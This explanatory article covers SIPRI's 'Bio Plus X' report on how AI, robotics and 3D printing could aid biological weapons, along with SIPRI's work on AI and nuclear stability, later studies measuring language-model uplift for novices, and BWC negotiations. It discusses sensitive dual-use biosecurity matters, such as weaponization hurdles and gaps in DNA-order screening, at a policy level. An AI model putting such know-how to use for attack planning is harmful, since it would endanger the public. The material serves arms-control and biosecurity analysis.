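# SIPRI's "Bio Plus X" report and its work on AI, converging technologies and nuclear stability

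## SIPRI's two projects and the ideas behind them

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. In March 2019 it published *Bio Plus X*, a report by Kolja Brockmann, Sibylle Bauer and Vincent Boulanin on how advances in other technologies could make biological weapons easier to develop, produce or use, and whether existing agreements can address those risks. The report focuses on artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and additive manufacturing, often called 3D printing, which builds objects layer by layer from a digital file. Over the following fifteen months, SIPRI published four works on AI and nuclear weapons.

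Boulanin worked on both subjects. In both, he and his co-authors treat AI as a collection of general-purpose techniques that can add some cognitive capability to many kinds of machine, including weapons. States have outlawed biological weapons, so the worry is who might acquire them. But nine states already have nuclear weapons, and the worry there is how their leaders would behave if they came to doubt their own forces.

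### Funding, methods and publications

The Swedish Parliament established SIPRI in 1966. The Swedish Government provides a substantial part of its funding through an annual grant, and the institute seeks outside money for its research. About 100 people work there, mostly using open sources.

The German Federal Foreign Office funded *Bio Plus X*. Brockmann and colleagues drew on their own earlier research, on interviews with national authorities and with technical experts in companies, universities and research institutes, and on three background papers by outside specialists. Elisabeth Bohm and Filippa Lentzos co-wrote one of these papers, and Eleonore Pauwels and Sergey Zavriev wrote one each. The report also drew on a session called "Bio plus X" at SIPRI's *2018 Stockholm Security Conference* in September. SIPRI had organized the conference around the criticism that specialists in its own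 field discuss biological terrorism, autonomous weapons and nuclear doctrine separately, although some of the most severe risks come from technologies in combination.

The report is based on informed judgement rather than measurement. Its authors ran no experiments, and they cite two of the background papers as unpublished, so readers cannot check them. SIPRI released the report on 14 March 2019. The press release, *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons* (2019), announced that it would be presented the next day at an arms control conference held by the ministry that had paid for the report.

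The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the nuclear project. SIPRI announced the grant as one of eight from Carnegie on emerging threats in nuclear security. Boulanin and his colleague Lora Saalman led the work. They hypothesized that the effect of military AI would vary by region, depending on factors such as the size of arsenals, how quickly armed forces adopt technology and the state of relations between rivals. SIPRI therefore held regional workshops in Stockholm in May 2018 (on Europe and North America), in Beijing in September 2018 (on East Asia) and in Colombo, Sri Lanka, in February 2019 (on South Asia). According to SIPRI, the Stockholm workshop drew over 35 academics, officials, soldiers and engineers from 14 countries, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

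A fourth workshop, in New York in May 2019, covered the regions together. According to the EastWest Institute's *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*, more than 25 experts worked through scenarios and discussed confidence-building measures, in which states exchange information to reduce suspicion.

The regional meetings produced three volumes of essays, all titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Boulanin (2019) edited the first, on Euro-Atlantic perspectives, which appeared in May 2019, two months after *Bio Plus X*. Saalman (2019) edited the East Asian volume, published in October 2019, and Petr Topychkanov (2020) edited the South Asian one, published in April 2020. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, came out in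 June 2020. The essays give the views of their individual authors, some of them from rival nuclear powers, while the final report gives the conclusions of SIPRI's own researchers. The report covers eight of the nine nuclear-armed states the project had set out to study, omitting Israel because it neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

Boulanin cited *Bio Plus X* in the first volume's footnotes as the parallel study for biological weapons, and Boulanin and colleagues cited it again when writing in 2020 about how emerging technologies affect arms control. SIPRI has since continued its nuclear work with *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* in June 2025 and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* in October 2025.

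### What a biological weapon is, and what the treaty bans

A biological weapon has two parts: an agent, meaning a disease-causing organism or a toxin, and a means of delivering it. Brockmann and colleagues distinguish weaponization from the simple malicious use of a germ. To weaponize an agent, someone has to select or alter it so that it infects the target, survives in the open air and withstands medical treatment. Means of delivery range from a hand-held spray or an injected pellet to a spray tank on an aeroplane. Aerosol particles must be the right size to settle in the lungs. Turning a dangerous culture in a flask into a weapon therefore takes further work, and arguments about how much a new technology helps an attacker often depend on how hard that work is.

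"Bio Plus X" also treats a state's capabilities as more useful to assess than its stockpiles. A government can acquire much of what a weapons programme needs through medical research, industrial production of biological agents and legitimate defensive work, which outsiders will find hard to distinguish from preparations for attack. Such knowledge and equipment are usually called dual-use because they serve both peaceful and hostile purposes.

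The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of these weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, in force since 1975, bans their development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling. *Bio Plus X* uses the abbreviation BTWC because the treaty's full title also names toxins. Brockmann and colleagues counted 183 parties at the start of 2019, a figure that includes a separate ratification by Taiwan.

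Article I of the BWC bans agents and toxins "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", together with equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile ends. Specialists call this a general-purpose criterion. The ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of germs, so a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to carry out an attack. It also covers a pathogen that nobody had imagined in 1972 if somebody makes it for hostile use, whether a chemist, a robot or software did most of the work. Export controls, the national licensing rules for sending sensitive goods, software or knowledge abroad, rely much more on lists of named items, which officials have to keep revising.

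Because the BWC bans purposes, somebody must judge them, but the treaty has no verification system and no inspectors to visit laboratories and check that members comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent organization in The Hague to implement it, whereas the BWC has had, since 2007, a support unit of three people with mainly administrative duties. An expert group studied possible verification measures in 1992–93, but the parties never agreed on a system. The treaty is also much vaguer about research than about development. Brockmann and colleagues reasonably count that as a weakness at a time when laboratory science moves quickly. For example, a scientist who makes a virus more transmissible in order to understand it may be doing nothing that the treaty clearly forbids.

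### Convergence and tacit knowledge

Convergence, the word in the subtitle of *Bio Plus X*, has no agreed definition. Some writers use it only when several technologies merge into a new discipline. Brockmann and colleagues use it for a process in which technologies and disciplines move closer together and interact, to differing degrees, without necessarily merging. They describe a spectrum, with chemistry and biology far along it. Additive manufacturing and tissue engineering overlap in one area, bioprinting, where a machine deposits living cells in layers to build tissue, but much of the work in each field doesn't involve the other.

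This definition is loose enough to cover almost any biology laboratory that uses a robot, and two technologies can converge without the combination being dangerous. It still suits a study of arms control because it focuses on particular applications and the institutions that divide responsibility for them. For example, a drone carrying a pathogen is a single weapon, but the members of the BWC discuss the pathogen, while a separate group of states, the Missile Technology Control Regime, sets export rules for the drone.

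Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing a task and that written instructions cannot fully convey. The authors use 3D printing as an example. Somebody who has a suitable printer and the digital file for a metal part must still choose the operating settings, handle and clean the machine, cut away the supports and finish the surface, and the quality of the part depends on how well they do this. Similarly, two people in a laboratory can follow the same protocol and only one may get the experiment to work.

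The idea matters for weapons because information spreads far more easily than skill. If a procedure requires hands-on skill, few people will be able to carry it out from a published recipe. Automation might weaken this barrier by having machines do some of the skilled work, and an AI system might weaken it by coaching a novice through the difficult steps. Brockmann and colleagues judged in 2019 that the barrier still held for most actors.

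### Strategic stability and the second strike

The nuclear project uses the concept of strategic stability, which has many definitions. Boulanin and colleagues take a narrow one with two parts. Crisis stability is the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability is the absence of an incentive to build up a nuclear force. They add a definition by the analyst Pavel Podvig, which Boulanin's 2019 volume had used on its own. It says that strategic stability exists when countries are confident that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional or other means. The two definitions belong together because that confidence removes both incentives.

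The confidence here is in second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike. Suppose, for illustration, that states A and B have 100 missiles each, and that ten missiles landing on either country would be a catastrophe no leader would accept. If A attacks first and destroys 60 of B's missiles, B still has 40, four times what it needs, so A gains nothing by attacking. B knows this too, and can wait when a radar shows something odd, because it could still retaliate if the attack turned out to be real. Neither side has a reason to fire first or to build more missiles.

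Suppose A now acquires better sensors, and B's generals believe a first strike would destroy 95 of their 100 missiles, leaving too few. B might adopt launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors report an attack and before the incoming warheads land. That would save the missiles, but if the report were wrong, B would have started a nuclear war. In a bad enough crisis, B might even fire first, following what strategists call "use it or lose it" reasoning. Both responses reduce crisis stability. B could instead build more missiles, but if A can still destroy 95 per cent of them, B needs 200 to be left with ten. A would then wonder how many of its own 100 missiles would survive an attack by 200 and have a reason to build more as well, so arms race stability would be lost.

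In the example, B acts on what it believes, so it may act even if A's sensors don't work and A has no thought of attacking. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argued in Boulanin's volume that the belief that an adversary could defeat its second strike might be enough to push a state into destabilizing action. This is the main reason SIPRI's researchers took an interest in AI that has no direct connection with nuclear weapons. Maaike Verbruggen noted in Topychkanov's volume that Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rely on submarines that are hard to find. Software that helps a navy search the ocean could therefore unsettle them. Missiles are also useless if the order to fire them never arrives, so a second strike depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warnings, decide on nuclear use and send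 orders.

The two-state model comes from the cold war and fits some regions badly. India has to consider both China and Pakistan, so forces it builds with one in mind may alarm the other. Topychkanov thought that stability in the narrow sense, where neither side has a reason to strike first, could still apply in South Asia, but that broader versions had limited use there.

Nuclear war could also begin without anybody having calculated that a first strike would be to their advantage. Boulanin and colleagues, following the political scientist Barry Posen, distinguish two ways this could happen. Accidental escalation comes from technical failure or unauthorized use. B's warning system might misidentify a scientific rocket as an attack, leading B to launch, or an officer might fire without orders. Inadvertent escalation is the unintended result of a decision to fight a conventional war, and it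 can happen even when no equipment malfunctions and everyone follows orders. For example, A might bomb B's radars to clear a path for its aircraft. If B also uses those radars to detect nuclear missiles, it could conclude from their loss that a nuclear strike is on its way.

Better testing and human checks on warning systems can make accidents rarer, but they would do little for B in the second case, where the danger depends on which targets A chooses and how quickly the two governments can talk to each other.

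## What Bio Plus X said about the risks, and how its judgements have held

In *Bio Plus X*, Brockmann and colleagues examined how much additive manufacturing, AI and robotics could each add to what an attacker could already do. They gave a new method little weight if an older one was easier, or if the new one didn't help with the hardest part of the work. AI researchers now call this added help "uplift", meaning how much a system improves a person's performance over what they could do with other resources. The comparison led Brockmann and colleagues to fairly calm conclusions in 2019, though they warned that further advances could simplify an attacker's work much more.

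### Additive manufacturing, AI and robotics

A 3D printer could make laboratory equipment, which might help a government conceal a weapons programme, or parts for a drone that spreads an agent. Bioprinted tissue could replace some animal testing. Bio Plus X found an easier route in each case. Much of the equipment was already sold online with few controls, and the skills for animal testing were more common than those for bioprinting. Any state could make the drone parts by ordinary means, and terrorists had simpler options too. Bio Plus X rated the risk from combining 3D printing with biology as moderate, which seems slightly high given how little advantage it found.

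They considered whether AI could help somebody design a weapon that harmed only certain people. Machine learning might find a shared vulnerability in genetic and medical records, and the US National Academies had suggested in a 2018 report that such weapons, long feared, could become more feasible. Brockmann and colleagues argued that only a determined group with ample resources would attempt to make one, and that most people who wanted to kill a particular person or group would use a gun or poison. They concluded that such weapons "may not represent an urgent or major risk". The comparison with guns is less reassuring if the attacker is a state, which might have both the resources and a reason to hide its part in an attack.

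AI might also help an attacker find changes that would make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Bio Plus X judged this possible in theory, but the attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to turn a DNA sequence into a working virus and produce it in quantity. Most terrorist groups lacked that skill and had no easy way to get it.

Robots could weaken part of that obstacle. They can run experiments day and night, which shortens the cycle of designing, building and testing, and cloud laboratories let customers operate the machines over the internet. Bio Plus X noted that these services required customers to belong to a company or university, so an attacker could not be fully anonymous. Cheap drones had made it easier to deliver an agent, but not to prepare one. Brockmann and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had used a drone to spread a weaponized agent.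 They judged the risk from nanorobots, microscopic devices that might carry an agent into the body, to be low because the devices were still experimental.

These ratings have no common scale, and Bio Plus X gave no overall rating for AI or robotics. Readers can follow the reasoning in each case but can't tell which of the three technologies caused the most concern.

Bio Plus X found four problems that all three technologies shared. Machines could take over steps that had needed a skilled person. Weapons could become more selective. Hackers could steal or alter the digital data on which the technologies depend, and experiments had already shown that tampering with a 3D printer's files could cause hard-to-detect faults. Governments would also struggle to control technologies that private companies develop and people can send abroad as files. The evidence for these claims was uneven. Digital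 files were clearly vulnerable and hard to control in 2019, but nobody had yet used genetic data to make a selective weapon.

### Uses in defence

Much of the technology that might help an attacker would also help a health ministry. Brockmann and colleagues described how machine learning could combine medical reports with other information, including social media posts, to spot an outbreak sooner. A group at Carnegie Mellon University had built a program that looks for unfamiliar symptoms in posts and flags recurring ones for scientists to investigate. Health workers had used portable sequencing laboratories to track Ebola in Guinea and Zika in Brazil. Software could combine their results with data on climate, farming and travel to forecast where a disease would appear next.

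Other benefits came from hardware. A "laboratory on a chip", which tests tiny amounts of fluid, could let a doctor identify a pathogen in minutes instead of days. Drones were already taking medicines and blood to remote places, and robots could handle dangerous material after an incident. A relief team with a 3D printer could make spare parts on site. These tools would all be useful in a natural epidemic or after a laboratory accident, so a government would benefit from them even if nobody used a biological weapon.

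After a suspicious outbreak, investigators also need to know whether someone caused it, and who. They could already detect genetic engineering in 2019, but this could take weeks, and Brockmann and colleagues expected machine learning to speed it up considerably. Proving guilt is harder. Ralf Trapp, a consultant on chemical and biological weapons, told the SIPRI researchers that the UN Security Council might reject a conclusion from an AI system whose reasoning nobody could inspect. AI might therefore show investigators where to look without giving them evidence that would persuade a sceptical government.

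The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) was similarly positive about defensive uses and put more weight on the rapid design of vaccines and antibodies. Its committee recommended a standing partnership between government and industry that could supply AI tools and computing power in an emergency. The committee also thought that AI might help companies that make custom DNA recognize dangerous orders, but that this needed more research.

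### Why expertise was expected to remain a barrier

Brockmann and colleagues were cautious about the risks mainly because automation covers only some of the steps in making a biological weapon. An attacker still needs expertise for the rest, and most attackers don't have it.

The strength of this barrier depends on how hard the steps that machines leave to the novice are, which Bio Plus X described but did not measure. Suppose that a project has five steps and that a novice has an even chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If machines make two of the steps certain, the chance rises to 12.5 per cent. Most attempts still fail, as the report's argument implies, but four times as many succeed. If the novice has only one chance in a thousand of completing one of the remaining steps, however, the overall chance stays below one in a thousand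 however easy the others become. Bio Plus X also said that digital data and synthetic biology had "already drastically reduced the barrier of entry", which is in tension with its reassurance.

Bio Plus X, written in early 2019, described machine learning mainly as pattern recognition, which could classify images, make predictions and find anomalies in large datasets. Its authors considered such systems brittle, meaning that they worked reliably only on the task they were built for. AI of that kind helps a scientist who already has data and knows what to ask. Capable language models, which answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language, came later. A beginner can describe a failed experiment to one of these models and ask what went wrong, so AI can now supply some of the expertise that the authors expected an attacker to lack.

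### Design tools and tests of knowledge

The 2019 argument held up well for specialized design tools, judging by the National Academies report of March 2025. The committee assessed whether AI trained on biological data, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, could do tasks of increasing difficulty. Available tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, although any harm would probably be local. They could model only a few specific features related to the virulence of existing pathogens, and none could design a virus from scratch. Suitable data were scarce, and physically producing a design remained a significant bottleneck. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* made a similar point in 2026, that somebody has to make and test a design to learn whether it has any practical value. The National Academies' findings are a committee's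 assessment, with no comparison group, and they describe the tools of early 2025.

Language models have advanced quickly on tests of knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments to answer difficult questions and complete computer tasks. Some could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet. The researchers estimated accuracy at about 5 per cent without AI and over 17 per cent with it, an increase of about three and a half times. Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.

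Two of their tests deal with laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and later models have taken the same tests alone. The table's scores for people come from Zhang and colleagues. The bottom row gives scores for three models from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and 13 from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic published the *System Card*, a document on a model's abilities and risks, with Claude Mythos 5.1.

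| Who answered | Virology Capabilities Test (% correct) | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (% correct) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novices with the internet | 5 | 10 |
| Experts with the internet | 22 | 31 |
| Novices with the internet and 2025 models | 28 | 41 |
| Models alone, as reported in late 2026 | 55–59 | 48–61 |

The experts' scores look low partly because a person must identify every correct statement in a set to get a mark. Experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and different organizations tested the people and the later models, so small gaps between their scores mean little. The newest models' lead over the experts is too large to dismiss on these grounds. However, the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures only knowledge, which is just part of what an attacker would need.

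Zhang and colleagues found that 2025 models working alone often did better than novices using them, which means many novices were not getting the best help the models could give. On one long virology task, AI made no clear difference, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the most useful published paper. The study was also limited because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, everyone knew which condition they were in, and nobody used laboratory equipment.

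Results from 2025 also varied with the type of question. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that all the models it tested beat the average human score on virology troubleshooting, but they all scored below 42 per cent, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates, on 108 open-ended questions about errors in common laboratory protocols.

An outside summary of Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for the model working as an agent. According to the summary (*Section 2*), people helped by the model still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using an older model.

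### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices carry out experiments, which is different from answering questions about them. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

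Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the comparison is inconclusive. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

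AI looked more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress. The group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but it may have given none.

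The trial offers some support for the importance of tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements. But more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Some skills that specialists regard as barriers may be easier to learn than they think, with or without AI.

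Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. They provided a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. But the models dated from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. The researchers cautioned against treating their result as a worst case. The result supports the 2019 judgement for beginners using the AI of that time, but is much weaker evidence about trained people or the models of late 2026.

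### Who gets the most help

Recent company assessments consider people with more training. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical education who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It does so as a precaution and admits that it is difficult to be sure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes similar caution about an earlier product, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. A company's decision to apply strong safeguards is therefore weak evidence that the expertise barrier has fallen.

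Anthropic also asked specialists to work with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave it a median of 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None considered it equal to a world-leading expert. The model made large numerical errors, presented guesses as figures and overstated how well its plans would work. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. Lack of expertise was therefore still a barrier in this exercise, but now because people needed expertise to judge the model's advice.

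A defensive exercise in the same assessment gave a different impression. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. With only five teams and none working without AI, the exercise can't show how much the model contributed, but it suggests that AI can help a trained biologist work in a neighbouring speciality, at least in planning.

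Anthropic had already warned in June 2026 that the previous model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reported that the company had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. Such people already have much of the expertise that Brockmann and colleagues expected most attackers to lack. The cases can't show how often novices try the same thing, but they make skilled users at least as important to study.

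Most of this evidence comes from a company judging its own product. A critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to run larger tests with people and to commission independent risk assessments. The models also change faster than they can be studied. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November, with strong biology safeguards on the public version and a less restricted version for approved organizations.

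### Whether the risks compound

The idea of convergence suggests that several technologies might be more dangerous together than separately. *Bio Plus X* contains little evidence for this, because Brockmann and colleagues mostly paired biology with one technology at a time. The four problems they identified are common to the technologies, but technologies can share a weakness without making one another more dangerous.

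Bio Plus X gave the robotic laboratory that produces data for AI as its main example of several technologies acting together. In April 2018 the US military research agency DARPA had awarded two companies, Transcriptic and Ginkgo Bioworks, a contract to improve biological engineering with this approach. Bio Plus X listed the project among the opportunities and did not work out how the same combination might help a weapons programme. Risks could plausibly compound in this way. The National Academies found in 2025 that a shortage of data was holding back the use of AI in biological design, and robots that run experiments around the clock could reduce it. Better models could then propose better experiments, which would produce more useful data. The National Academies committee advised the US government to watch for important new data sets as an early sign of new capabilities.

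The effects of technologies could also multiply if they helped with different steps of the same project. In the five-step example above, making one step certain would double the chance of success. If AI did this for one step and a robot did it for another, the chance would quadruple. If AI had already made a step certain, a robot that helped with the same step would add nothing.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by comparing people who had AI, an automated laboratory, both or neither. Hong and colleagues compared only people with and without AI, all of whom did the laboratory work by hand. They warned that their results might not apply to language models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

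## What Bio Plus X proposed for arms control, and what came of it

Brockmann and colleagues concluded that governments had organized arms control around separate technologies, while the technologies increasingly interacted. Each treaty body and ministry has its own mandate, which mostly keeps combinations of technologies off the agenda. In 2019, for example, every group of states that coordinates export controls was discussing 3D printing, including the Australia Group, whose members agree on common control lists for chemical and biological items. But no member of the Biological Weapons Convention had submitted a working paper on 3D printing to the treaty's expert meetings, where the subject came up only at side events. The export control groups also resisted discussing their overlapping lists together, mainly because they had different members.

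The BWC was poorly placed to bring these discussions together. Its small support unit had no specific role in reviewing science, and members had to shorten their 2018 annual meeting because some contributions had not been paid. Members could submit papers on scientific developments, but the same few states usually did so, often at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has a scientific advisory board of 25 experts, who serve as individuals, not government representatives. They report regularly on new science, advise on request and prepare a larger review every five years.

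### When a scientific paper needs an export licence

Export controls work best on goods, which customs officers can stop at a border. By 2019 a company could email a 3D printing file, and a researcher could send genetic data to a cloud laboratory in another country. Licensing rules already covered many such transfers, and "catch-all" clauses extend the rules to unlisted items that a buyer may want for a weapons programme. The rules are harder to enforce on digital transfers because there is no shipment to inspect, and many states lacked the capacity to audit the transfers companies made.

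Controls on knowledge can also affect ordinary science. In 2012, the Dutch licensing authority decided that a paper on H5N1 influenza contained sensitive information and required the researcher to apply for an export licence. He applied for the licence and received it, but he also challenged the decision in court and lost. US scientists published similar work after a national biosecurity advisory board became involved, but their licensing authority did not intervene. Brockmann and colleagues thought that differences between the two teams' research might partly explain the governments' different responses.

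The rules of the Australia Group and the European Union (EU) exempt "basic scientific research", meaning work aimed at fundamental knowledge rather than a practical result. Research on a dangerous disease can have both aims. Officials who interpret the exemption broadly may let harmful details spread, while a narrow interpretation requires them to judge the science themselves and may delay researchers who are competing to publish first. The Dutch case is better evidence of the burden of control than of its benefit, since the authority granted the licence and comparable American work appeared anyway.

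### The 17 recommendations

Brockmann and colleagues made 17 recommendations, 11 of them for governments to carry out alone or together. The rest were for universities, industry and amateur biologists. Amateur biologists often work in shared community laboratories, and they began agreeing on their own codes of ethics in 2011.

| Addressed to | Number | Proposals |
|---|---:|---|
| National governments | 6 | Monitor new technology through a cross-ministry group; map relevant laboratories and companies; commission parliamentary studies; expand outreach; pay for more export control audits; support research on detecting biological attacks and identifying the attacker |
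| Multilateral bodies and the EU | 5 | Create a BWC scientific advisory board; reform the BWC's working practices; hold events on convergence; discuss how to limit misuse of commercial biotechnology; strengthen the EU's contacts with industry and biosafety associations |
| Universities | 3 | Make courses on ethics, biosafety and law compulsory for science students; assess technology across disciplines; deepen cooperation between national academies |
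| Industry | 1 | Strengthen self-governance and compliance standards |
| Amateur biologists | 2 | Hold biosecurity workshops for community laboratories; promote responsible science internationally, for example through competitions |

"Bio Plus X" proposed a cross-ministry "Biology Plus X" working group that would bring together officials responsible for foreign affairs, the economy, health, science and education, along with those who issue and enforce export licences. A science ministry that learned of a new cloud laboratory could then ask the licensing officials whether anyone was checking the laboratory's foreign customers. A government could set up the group cheaply and without waiting for other countries, but the group would have no new powers.

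The list has no costs, deadlines or order of priority, and much of it relies on persuasion. One of the less prominent proposals addressed the BWC's central difficulties. Brockmann and colleagues suggested letting members make some decisions between the five-yearly review conferences, and recording proposals in meeting reports even when some states opposed them.

### Checking who orders DNA and laboratory work

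Brockmann and colleagues wanted governments to discuss guidance on how cloud laboratories should screen their customers. The laboratories could also keep databases of orders and use them to build a list of trusted customers. The list would speed up legitimate work, but it might well include a scientist with harmful intentions at a respected institute. A laboratory would therefore also need to examine what each customer was asking its robots to do.

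Several companies that make DNA to order had already formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, whose members check their customers and examine questionable orders individually. By 2019 it had seven members, with about 80 per cent of the international commercial market between them, but an attacker could look for a supplier in the remaining 20 per cent. Screening was also expensive for small companies, and long supply chains made it hard to identify the final user or connect related orders. Brockmann and colleagues suggested spreading the consortium's standards to the rest of the industry, which they thought could reduce the risk without a large expansion of export controls.

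The US government later used research funding to encourage screening. Under a White House framework of April 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Such a condition gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but does not bind a supplier that sells only to private customers. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

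### The negotiations over a scientific advisory body

Other specialists had called for a BWC science forum before SIPRI did, so later progress towards one is not evidence of SIPRI's influence. The main opportunity came in 2022, when the treaty's review conference created a working group to strengthen the BWC. The conference also proposed two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and the other to promote the peaceful cooperation that Article X of the treaty promises to members. Diplomats have treated them as a pair, so a dispute over money for cooperation can also delay scientific advice.

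A trial meeting of an advisory body took place in Trieste, Italy, in 2024. That December the working group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, proposed a special conference to set up both mechanisms. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal, and Russia blocked this one. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the talks, wrote in CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) that the objection concerned whether one paragraph of the 2022 conference's decisions applied to the paragraphs on the two mechanisms.

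In a furious speech, which Guthrie reproduced in CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024), Meyer complained that members would now have to finish every agenda item before either mechanism could start. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, rejected Russia's reading of the text.

In the same month, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) called for a scientific advisory committee, mobile medical units and a procedure for investigating alleged breaches of the treaty, so Russia was not against scientific advice in principle. Its stated objection was procedural, but settling everything together would also have given it more leverage to obtain its other proposals.

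Russia has separately objected to how observers might take part in the BWC's annual meetings. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the meetings since 2022 had been brief and procedural as a result. The BWC Meeting of States Parties in December 2025 again failed to agree on its rules of procedure. CBW Events reported that about a dozen delegations spoke on the subject and none explicitly supported Russia.

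Meyer kept working on the science mechanism and in August 2025 presented a version based on the chemical weapons board, as Guthrie recorded in CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). This version was close to what Brockmann and colleagues had recommended six years earlier. The working group was due to finish that December, but by then members had agreed on only about half of the draft report, and they scheduled further sessions for 2026. Guthrie criticized Iran for repeatedly proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported.

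By August 2026 much of the design was in place. Experts would serve as individuals, and temporary groups could study particular subjects. A Review Group would report to members every year and compile its findings for each review conference. Members had not settled what should happen if an expert failed to declare a conflict of interest, or how far the new bodies would have to work by consensus. If every scientific report needed unanimous approval, a government could block an inconvenient finding, as it can block a treaty decision.

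Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, but CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) also describes disputes involving many other states. Russia wanted members to consider its proposal for reporting on military laboratories overseas. Iran submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. The United States opposed letting a trust fund for cooperation accept money from outside the treaty's membership, but did not make its concerns clear. That restriction would exclude the EU, and the Netherlands said it would then be unlikely to contribute either. India pointed out that the fund's supporters had already given up on paying for it from members' compulsory contributions.

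Guthrie considered transfer controls probably the hardest subject. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge export licence refusals, which they see as conflicting with the promise of peaceful cooperation. Exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to decide whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) likewise described the issue as deeply contested after the August session. The dispute complicates the 2019 recommendations, which included both stricter export control audits and a new advisory board, because states that resent the controls can withhold their consent from the board.

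By the end of the August session, members had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure may overstate how close the talks are to success, because all of these agreements are provisional and no state is bound by them if the report as a whole fails. Bencini, speaking on his last working day in Geneva, was optimistic but warned that the whole process could collapse. Some delegates privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggested the Geneva Protocol, which could cover investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice that investigators might need. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so its members would not have to balance a science body against one for cooperation.

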